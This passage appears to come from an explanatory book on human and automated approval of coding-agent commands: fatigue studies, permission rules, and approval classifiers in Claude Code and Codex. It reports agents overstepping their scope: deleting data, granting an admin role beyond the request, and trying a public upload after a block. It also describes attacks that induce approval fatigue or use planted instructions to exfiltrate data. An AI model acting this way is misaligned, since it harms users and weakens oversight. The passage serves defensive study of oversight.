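A user's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch dangerous commands. Nobody knows what share of the commands that agents propose are dangerous, but suppose it is one in 1,000. A user who answers 10,000 approval prompts then sees ten dangerous commands. If they approve 97% of the prompts, they refuse 300 commands, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. They might refuse harmless commands for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. A user who refused only the ten dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of the prompts and so look more careless.

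The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of prompts may have changed too, because users can store rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and from March those who found the prompts most annoying could switch to auto mode.

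The 39% figure shows that users are willing to refuse an agent, but it doesn't measure how well they notice danger. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns choices that the user often has an opinion about. Since most requests leave a lot out, users also have more to object to in a plan than in a typical command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Many plan rejections are probably part of planning together.

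Users who click through prompts may still be supervising the agent at other times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. But interrupting helps only if the user has time to do it, and the deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

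To find out whether people read approval prompts, researchers need a command that an attentive reader would refuse. Planting one is much more efficient than waiting for one to occur naturally, because at the assumed rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,053 ordinary prompts would contain about one dangerous command.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because the study changed only the text on the screen.

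Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by only about two percentage points in either direction. The approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining two numbers follow by subtraction:

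| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone and 13.6% for human review alone.

The testers were also less useful as a second check because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 15% of the planted commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. Some of the planted commands may have been less obvious than others to both the testers and the classifier.

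At the assumed rate of one dangerous command in 1,000, a user who answers 100 prompts a day would see one every ten working days. If the user refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, one would run about every 12 working days. With the classifier alone, one would run about every 91 working days, provided that real dangers are as easy to recognise as the planted ones. If only one command in 100,000 is dangerous, all these intervals are a hundred times as long, and even a user who misses most of the dangerous commands would go more than four years between accidents. A person can therefore read very few prompts, never have an accident, and conclude that they are careful enough.

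### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed about the same over the session.

This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and they would have read prompts carelessly from the start. Randomly timing the planted command would reduce this problem, but Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the timing was chosen or give the number of testers behind each figure.

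About 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had answered many prompts, so fatigue within the session can explain only the later drop of 12 percentage points in the share who rejected it. The testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, read the command without recognising the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment. Shorter sessions would help with fatigue but not with these other possible causes.

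The average also doesn't show how attention differs between people. A 13.6% refusal rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt while the others read none, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. The experiment can't distinguish these because it tested each person only once. If the first is closer to the truth, approval prompts protect a minority of users quite well. Anthropic acknowledged in March that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured ordinary testers rather than the most careful ones.

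### Would people do better with their own files?

The testers had nothing to lose, and approving a destructive command can be sensible in a disposable test environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People working on their own files might therefore refuse dangerous commands more often than the testers did.

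Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than real use. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Many dangerous commands in real use are harder to recognize, such as the short command that could have started the script in the junction case. It is hard to tell whether the 13.6% figure is too low or too high for ordinary work.

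Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published to support a change to its own product. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the article leaves out details that would matter to anyone who tried, including the text of the planted commands. It describes the participants as professional testers, but its chart caption, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who doesn't know the shell could read a dangerous command word by word and still approve it.

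The article also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without this figure a refusal rate is hard to interpret, because a person who refused everything would catch every danger. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, a 17% refusal rate for dangerous ones early in a session shows that they could tell the difference to some extent, but a rate of 5% after 50 prompts would be little better than refusing at random.

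Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He objects to the classifier, because one that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but not of its finding about how people respond to approval prompts.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could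 be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Still, the manual sessions show that people don't catch every harmful action even when the stakes are real.

The experiment also leaves out dangers that take private knowledge to recognise, which people should be best at noticing. Its planted commands were visibly dangerous, whereas Ana needed to know her own setup to catch `find ~` or the deletion of `shop-train-2`. In cases like Ana's, a person who reads the prompt might add far more than 0.6 percentage points.

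### A study in which people refused more often

In Yan's study of people without software backgrounds, one group of 34 participants had to allow or refuse each of the 18 actions in a simulated day. They blocked the seven actions that went beyond the task 59.6% of the time. That is more than four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, though Yan's study was not a replication of it.

Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so a lack of stakes probably doesn't fully explain the 13.6%. Yan's prompts also differed in at least three ways. There were only 18, and participants spent about eight seconds on each. The prompts described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. And seven of the 18 actions (39%) were outside the task, so participants regularly saw something they had reason to refuse. Yan didn't vary these features one at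 a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The average of 59.6% covers large differences between actions:

| Action outside the task | Participants who approved it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
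| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Most of these approvals are not errors in the way that approving a destructive command is. Nobody had asked for the call to the airport, but a traveller might well be glad of it. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the actions. The variation between actions suggests that participants read the descriptions and responded to what each action would do. But a third of them approved a permanent deletion that was not part of the task, even though the sessions were short and the wording was plain.

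This gives some reason to think better prompts could help in the shell, at least for commands whose effect the harness can state as plainly as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet".

### What practitioners report about themselves

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of their 115 survey respondents, 107 answered these questions:

| How respondents handle requests | Share |
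|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people gave several answers, which makes sense because many people read some prompts carefully and skim others. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate.

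One practitioner in the interviews reads each request before approving it but finds this exhausting. Another thinks frequent prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others approve without much thought when they have a deadline. Fatigue and time pressure both lead to careless approval, but they need different remedies, since someone in a hurry may approve even the first prompt of the day without reading it.

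The 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% who refused a dangerous command are drawn from different groups of people and measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that most of the first group are wrong about themselves. Reading a command, recognising its danger and refusing it are separate steps, and a person can fail at any of them. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read the planted command carefully, and all the refusals came from this group, about 28.5% of the careful readers would have refused. That is surprisingly low if the command was as obviously dangerous as Anthropic suggests, so the share of testers who read it carefully was probably below 47.7%.

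People might overstate how carefully they read for several reasons. Most developers know that they are supposed to read what they approve. They are also more likely to remember the few prompts that made them stop than the hundreds they clicked through. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and online communities, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more willing to take part. The wording of the question also matters. In another part of the same survey, 70.1% reported paying close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who reported reading requests carefully.

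A different group of users reported reading prompts much less carefully. Before testing a new permission system, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn about their habits. Only three (19%) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the gap between 19% and 47.7% shows that neither figure should be given much weight.

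The 76.6% who look harder at deletions must first notice that a command deletes data. That is easy with `rm -rf`, but not with `python clean_mirror.py` or `sort names > names`. Glancing at every request and carefully reading only those that look risky is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a risky command looks harmless.

Yan measured the gap between intention and behaviour more directly. Before the simulated day began, participants saw examples of actions and chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do such a thing. In the group that also wrote standing rules, participants later received 56 prompts for actions they had themselves marked "never", and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, which prompts are meant to allow. But 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one such action, so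 people's earlier answers only roughly predict what they will refuse.

Feeling in control is no better a guide. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems, including the one that blocked the least overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. Although participants were attentive enough to run tests and inspect outputs, they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they had no sign during the task that they had missed it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success in finding defects varied substantially.

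### Habituation, and warnings that people heed

Researchers studied inattention to security messages long before coding agents existed. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly without consequence. Unlike fatigue, it may persist after rest. A user who comes back rested on Monday morning has still learned that approval prompts almost never matter.

Salerno and colleagues relate their findings to earlier research on permissions and warnings. In 2012, when Android phones listed what an app could access before the user installed it, Felt and colleagues found that users paid limited attention to these permissions and had limited understanding of them. In 2018, Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study habituation, in which people tune out warnings they see repeatedly. Approval prompts probably cause habituation too,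 because they look alike and appear often, and approving them almost never causes harm.

However, people don't click through every warning that interrupts their work. *Alice in Warningland*, a large field study of browser security warnings that Akhawe and Felt published in 2013, found that users heeded many of them.

Differences from browser warnings may also explain why approval prompts do worse. A browser warning appears only when the browser has detected a possible problem, so seeing one is a reason to worry. An approval prompt usually appears because that kind of command requires approval, and it looks the same for `npm test` as for a command that deletes the home folder. Leaving a suspicious website is also easy when another site will do, whereas refusing a command can stop the task the user wanted done. A prompt that appeared rarely, and only for a stated reason, would be more like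 a browser warning. This explanation is an inference, since the browser study didn't test agents.

### When asking more often protects less

If users read each successive prompt less carefully, a harness that requests approval for more commands may stop fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates this with two imaginary systems. One requests approval only five times, and the user reads each request carefully. The other requests approval for everything, and after three hundred harmless requests the user approves a malicious one without reading it. Turan concludes that the safest rate of requests is lower than one for every action.

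Anthropic's two figures show how good a filter would have to be. Suppose a harness that asks about everything shows the dangerous command after more than 50 others, when the user catches 5% of such commands. A second harness asks only about the few commands that it considers riskiest and lets the rest run, so the user stays at the early rate of 17%. If the second harness picks out the dangerous command with probability *s*, the chance that the user stops it is:

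```
0.17 × s
```

This exceeds 5% whenever *s* is above about 0.29, so the second harness would protect the user slightly better even if it missed two of every three dangerous commands. The calculation takes both figures at face value and ignores the possibility that people read more carefully when they know that every prompt has passed a filter. Neither harness protects these users much, because even with a perfect filter they would approve 83% of the dangerous commands they saw.

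Someone who wants a harmful command approved can exploit the same decline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause such fatigue, or to show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. An attacker who has planted instructions in a file could have the agent propose fifty harmless commands before a harmful one, so even a user who read every command would find nothing wrong until the fifty-first.

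## Permission given in advance

People read approval prompts less carefully as the prompts add up, so a harness is designed to allow or block many commands without asking. Some of these decisions are built into the harness. The user makes others by giving permission once for commands that the agent has not written yet. A stored allow rule lets matching commands run without an approval prompt, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule forces a prompt.

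### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the order in which the harness checks a shell command:

1. If any deny rule matches, the command doesn't run.
2. If any ask rule matches, the user gets an approval prompt.
3. If an allow rule matches, or the command is on a built-in list of read-only commands, it runs.
4. Otherwise, the session's permission mode decides.

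A more specific rule doesn't override a general one. A user who denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, can't make an exception by allowing `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files.

The built-in list includes `find`, so Claude Code runs `find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print` in Ana's folder without asking. If the model leaves out the quotes around `*.log`, Claude Code asks first, because the shell could expand the asterisk to a file name that `find` would treat as an option. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks before any `find` command with `-delete`, even if Ana has a rule that allows `find *`.

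The permission mode covers whatever the rules leave open. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six:

| Mode | What happens to a shell command that no rule settles |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | It runs seven common file commands, including `rm`, inside the working folder and asks about most others |
| Plan | The agent explores and writes a plan; the user or the approval classifier usually reviews its commands |
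| Auto | The approval classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses the command |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code runs the command |

Accept-edits mode lets the agent run `rm notes.txt` in Ana's project folder without asking. The agent still asks before running `find . -name notes.txt -delete`, which removes the same file.

In bypass mode, the agent runs almost everything without asking, so allow rules make no difference, but deny rules still apply. Claude Code also stops at an `rm` command it recognises as targeting the whole disk or the home folder, unless the user has turned that check off. This should catch a command like the one that deleted a developer's family photos, which ended in `~/`. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent can't do damage.

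### How a rule matches a command

A rule contains a pattern, and the harness compares the pattern with the command's text. There are four common kinds:

| Kind | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | `npm test` | That command and no other |
| Prefix | `["git", "log"]` | Any command whose first two words are `git` and `log` |
| Wildcard | `git log *` | `git log`, alone or followed by anything |
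| Regular expression | `^git log( --oneline)?$` | `git log`, with or without that one option |

A regular expression is a notation for describing text. It is the most precise kind of pattern and the easiest to get wrong. In the example, `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the command, and the question mark makes the part in brackets optional.

A small change to a wildcard can also change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches `ls` with any arguments, but `ls*`, without the space, also matches `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. `git *` covers every Git command, including those that discard work.

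Codex CLI's rules match commands by prefix. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the `--repo` option comes between `pr` and `view`. If an allow rule misses a command, the user only gets an unnecessary prompt, but a deny rule that misses a command gives no protection.

*Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026) explains that a Codex rule can allow a command, ask the user to approve it, or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. The person who writes a rule can also list commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them. This is useful because few people can predict every command a pattern will match.

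Zhong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses shows how much the starting points differ:

| Harness | Shell rules supplied | Patterns users can write | Built-in file tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Wildcard | Ask |
| Codex CLI | 120 | Prefix | Ask before reading, refuse to write |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Regular expression | Refuse |
| Copilot in VS Code | 122 | Regular expression, but no ask rules | Refuse |

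The number of rules doesn't show how strict a harness is, since one broad rule can cover more commands than fifty narrow ones. Most users never see these lists of rules, so the default settings matter more for them. Codex also runs commands inside a sandbox by default, so OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes approvals as one of two layers of protection.

### What "don't ask again" stores

Users can also give standing permission from an approval prompt, without writing a rule. In Anthropic's published example, the prompt for `npm test` includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". If the user chooses it, Claude Code saves an allow rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session in that repository. According to Anthropic, permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

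When a command has several parts, Claude Code saves a rule for each part that needs approval. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is on the read-only list. Codex writes its rules to a file in the user's home folder, so a permission given in one project can apply in another.

The stored rule can be much broader than the command on the screen. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that followed a request to replace "hello" in one file and offered "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command shown would make one replacement in `../foo`, but `sed -i` can change the text of any file it can reach.

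Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything that the rule would allow. The user can then see the rule's wording but still has to work out its consequences. For example, a rule allowing `npm test *` will still apply after the test script changes.

Ana can't save a rule for her log command, `find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`, because the rule would treat the asterisk as a wildcard. Claude Code does accept an exact rule for a deletion without an asterisk, such as `find build -type f -delete`. For commands like Ana's, Anthropic advises approving each run or writing a hook, a small program that answers in the user's place.

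### A certainty score as permission

*ai-cli* (2026) is a small open-source program that turns requests into commands. Each command comes with a risk label, "safe" or "risky", and a certainty from 0 to 100, both apparently supplied by the model. By default, the program runs a command without asking if the label is "safe" and the certainty is at least 80, and asks for confirmation otherwise. Users can change the threshold or require confirmation every time. The documentation also lists twelve allowed programs, including `git`, `cat` and `find`, but its decision table shows the same outcome whether or not a command is on the list.

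A certainty of 80 would be informative if about 80% of the commands with that score were right. The documentation doesn't report any test of this, and it doesn't define what the score measures. A high score could mean only that the command is valid Bash, not that it uses the folder the user meant.

Even an accurate score would give limited protection. If 95% of the commands scored at 95 were right, someone who ran twenty of them a day would run about one wrong command a day. Most of these would do no harm if the "safe" label was right, so the label matters more than the score.

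The label and the score are also unlikely to fail independently. A model that doesn't account for `find` evaluating its expression in order could, through that one mistake, write Ana's faulty command, label it safe and give it a high score. Any competent model should label a command that deletes files "risky", but the protection then depends on that one judgement. The program's documentation tells users to review every command before running it, which they can't do for a command that runs without confirmation.

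### Rules judge text, but harm lies in effects

Allowing an interpreter, a program that runs code in a particular language, shows the main weakness of rules. A developer whose agent keeps running short Python scripts may well allow `python *`. Although this rule names only one program, it lets the agent do anything that Python can do with the user's rights, including deleting files, reading passwords and sending data over the network.

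Two kinds of failure that Zhong and colleagues counted in their 290 reports come from this gap: file rules that didn't apply to the shell (77 reports) and filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect (52). A longer list of patterns doesn't close the gap, because different commands can have the same effect, and the same command can have different effects depending on its arguments and the files around it.

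Harnesses have improved since those reports, which end in March 2026. Claude Code now applies its file rules to some shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, and to the files named in redirections. A rule that allows `git commit *` therefore doesn't let the command redirect its output to arbitrary files. But these checks don't cover a script that opens files itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary" around the program.

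Another approach is to label a tool with its effect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before using a connected app's tool that is marked as destructive. This helps only if the tool's maker has marked it correctly.

Rules that check each step separately can also allow a series of permitted steps that together cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then sends to the auditor. A rule about the last step would allow this because the user has permitted both the sending tool and the recipient, and the rule doesn't examine what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

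The proposed remedy is a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others and compares the result with the user's original restriction. In tests with one agent on constructed email, document and purchasing tasks, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't classify cut the share of unsafe effects that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. A shell is harder to monitor this way, because a single command can start programs that read and write hundreds of files.

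### How much standing permission people give

Anthropic published figures for June 2026 on how Claude Code users set up their permissions:

| Setting | Share |
|---|---|
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Had a rule for an interpreter, such as Python | another 43% |
| Had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
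| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that let the agent do almost anything and so gave little protection. If they are shares of rule writers only, about 24% of all users had such a rule.

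The figures supported Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default, so the company had a reason to highlight careless settings. The figures also don't show how many users had confined the agent to a container, where a broad rule does less damage. The 25% is a share of sessions rather than users, and one person can start many sessions.

*Stop asking me*, a blog post from March 2026, recommends approving reads in advance but not writes. Its setup follows this rule for connected services, listing individually the Slack functions that the agent may use to read channels, but it also allows `Bash(*)`, which covers every shell command, including deployments to a live system. The blogger relies on "workflow discipline" to prevent unwanted deployments, expecting Claude Code to deploy only when explicitly asked, but the harness doesn't enforce this.

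In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, or 28%, the user had let the agent run everything without approval. This is close to the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode, but the similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is as safe as the alternatives. The reports cover 13 harnesses over two years, while the sessions come from one harness in one month, and the people who choose bypass mode may also do different work.

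Zhong and colleagues count rigid policies in 130 reports and see them as part of the cause. A permissive policy let agents overwrite credential files and change an editor's security settings, while a strict one blocked ordinary work and led users to switch protection off. If they are right, many people choose bypass mode because the available rules don't suit their task.

### When users wrote rules about effects

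If rules fail because they are based on a command's text, rules based on its effects might work better. Yan tested this in the simulated day described earlier, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task.

The study had 113 participants and compared three designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four effects: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Researchers had classified the actions by effect beforehand, so a wrong classification during the session couldn't affect the result.

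Participants who wrote rules, together with the rules themselves, blocked the smallest share of the extra actions, about 40%, compared with 59.6% when people decided on every action and 53.9% when the model helped. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than deciding every time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the model-assisted design was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

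This was mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When later asked about the extra actions, they approved two-thirds of them. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the same ones.

Rules that settled the matter performed much better. Together they blocked 67% of the extra actions they covered, with "never" rules blocking 31 and "allow" rules letting 15 through. But "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with, so the 67% doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to choose a firm rule.

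It is less clear why people approved more after choosing "ask". They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. People who wanted to refuse certain actions may also have chosen "never" for them, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. This can't explain the whole difference, because the 40% figure already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

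Most participants were randomly assigned, which supports the comparison. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, but the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among those recruited before that. The study's setting still differs from the shell. The agent acted only in a simulation, and a developer who uses the same few commands every day may find it easier to write a firm rule than someone deciding about "private information" in general.

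Applying such rules to real tools would also introduce errors. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort tools by their effects. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. It judged each tool by its name and description and didn't look at individual calls, so it couldn't distinguish a `find` call with `-delete`, which deletes files, from one without it.

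### When a narrow rule is the right answer

A narrow allow rule works well when the command comes up often, its effect hardly varies, and a mistake is easy to repair. `find build -type f -delete` can meet these conditions in a project whose `build` folder holds only files that the next build will recreate. Approving it repeatedly adds nothing, and removing the prompt leaves the user more attention for other prompts. An exact rule for `npm test` is also reasonable if the user knows what the project's tests do and accepts that the script may change. Claude Code keeps narrow rules like these in auto mode but sets aside broad ones, such as those for interpreters.

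Ana could get a similar rule for her logs by putting the command in a script, replacing the dot with her project's full path, and allowing only that script. The harness would then match fixed text with no wildcard, and the deletion wouldn't depend on the current folder. She should keep the script where the agent can't edit it, since the rule would otherwise allow any command the agent added to it.

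Good candidates for rules are hard to find. Yan suggests that a tool could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Codex already proposes prefixes, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may result from fatigue. Approvals given without reading the commands are no evidence that the next command is safe. A proposal would be more useful if it showed which other commands the rule would allow, so that the user could judge its scope.

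Deny rules are worth writing even though they aren't a complete barrier. A model that issues a forbidden command by mistake usually writes it in its ordinary form, which the rule will catch. The harness also keeps applying the rule throughout a long session, whereas an instruction such as "don't push" can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation. For this reason, Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee, though it covers only commands that match the pattern.

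Narrow allow rules work best with "don't ask" mode when a job runs unattended, such as an automatic test after each code change. In this mode, Claude Code refuses anything that would normally need an approval prompt. If the person who set up the job forgot to allow a command, the job stops instead of running the command, and that person can read the refusal later and decide whether to allow it.

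## Approval by a second model

A stored rule compares patterns with a command's text, and users who answer many approval prompts stop reading them closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by using a second model, called an approval classifier, to decide whether to approve a command. Unlike a rule, the classifier can take the user's request into account. A rule that allows `find *` permits all four of Ana's commands, but a classifier can judge whether her request to "delete old logs" extends to her whole home folder.

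Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers and described it as a safer alternative to bypass mode. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan, unless the user has chosen another mode. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses anything that would need approval. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

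OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox, and Auto-review decides only about actions that need to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this division with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Without Auto-review, the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. OpenAI released a new version around the end of July, so these figures describe an older one.

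### What the classifier looks for

Auto mode comes with more than twenty block rules, written in ordinary language. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, such as overwriting the history on a Git server
- weakening security, such as turning off logging
- acting on something the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar repository
- skipping review or affecting other people, such as deploying to a live system

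By default, the classifier treats everything as "outside" except the working folder and the remote repositories already configured for it. A company can add its own servers and storage to these exceptions by describing them in plain sentences, so the classifier may allow an upload at one company and block the same upload at another.

Anthropic also instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it is worded. The classifier treats commands joined with `&&` as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script. Matching a command against a pattern such as `python *` can't account for the whole chain or the script's contents.

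Many of the remaining cases then depend on what the user typed. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a few rules block an action whatever the user has said, including the rule against sending private data to an outside destination. Most of the others can be overridden by a listed exception or by an explicit request, which must describe the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, Ana's "delete old logs" shouldn't authorise `find ~ -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`, but "delete every log in my home folder that is more than 30 days old" should.

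OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists similar criteria: sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, doing lasting damage to security settings, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible harm. Auto-review, too, can approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested.

In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Administrators sometimes want to assign such a role, but the classifier blocked it here because it gave far more access than the user had asked for.

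### After a block

A block doesn't normally end the session. Both products give the agent a reason for the block and let it look for a safer way. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In OpenAI's illustration, Auto-review denied seven actions. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three led to a question to the user.

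This makes a mistaken block fairly cheap, because it usually costs one more attempt. But an agent that keeps running into blocks needs a person:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| When automatic review stops | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens then | Claude Code goes back to approval prompts | Codex interrupts the agent's turn |
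| How the user can reverse a denial | Mark the action for a retry, or state the intention in the next message | Approve one retry of exactly that action |

In both Codex and Claude Code, a user's approval doesn't always override a denial. In Codex, the retry goes through Auto-review again with the user's approval added to the context. The reviewer can still deny the action if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, a user who wants to send data somewhere that the strictest rules forbid has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

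Users can also require their own approval for particular commands in auto mode by writing an ask rule. With a rule for `git push`, for example, the user sees a prompt for ordinary pushes while the classifier handles the rest. The classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so a line such as "never force-push" guides both it and the agent.

Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking what the user meant, unless the request clearly depends on an answer. When Ana asks it to "delete old logs", the best protection might be a quick question such as "Only the ones in this project?", because no classifier can answer that for her.

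### A fast filter and a slower review

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a one-word answer, with instructions from Anthropic to block when in doubt. Any action it allows runs. If it blocks an action, the same model evaluates the action again, writing out its reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so only the rest need this slower, more expensive review.

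Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for both stages together. Here they are with the percentages converted into counts:

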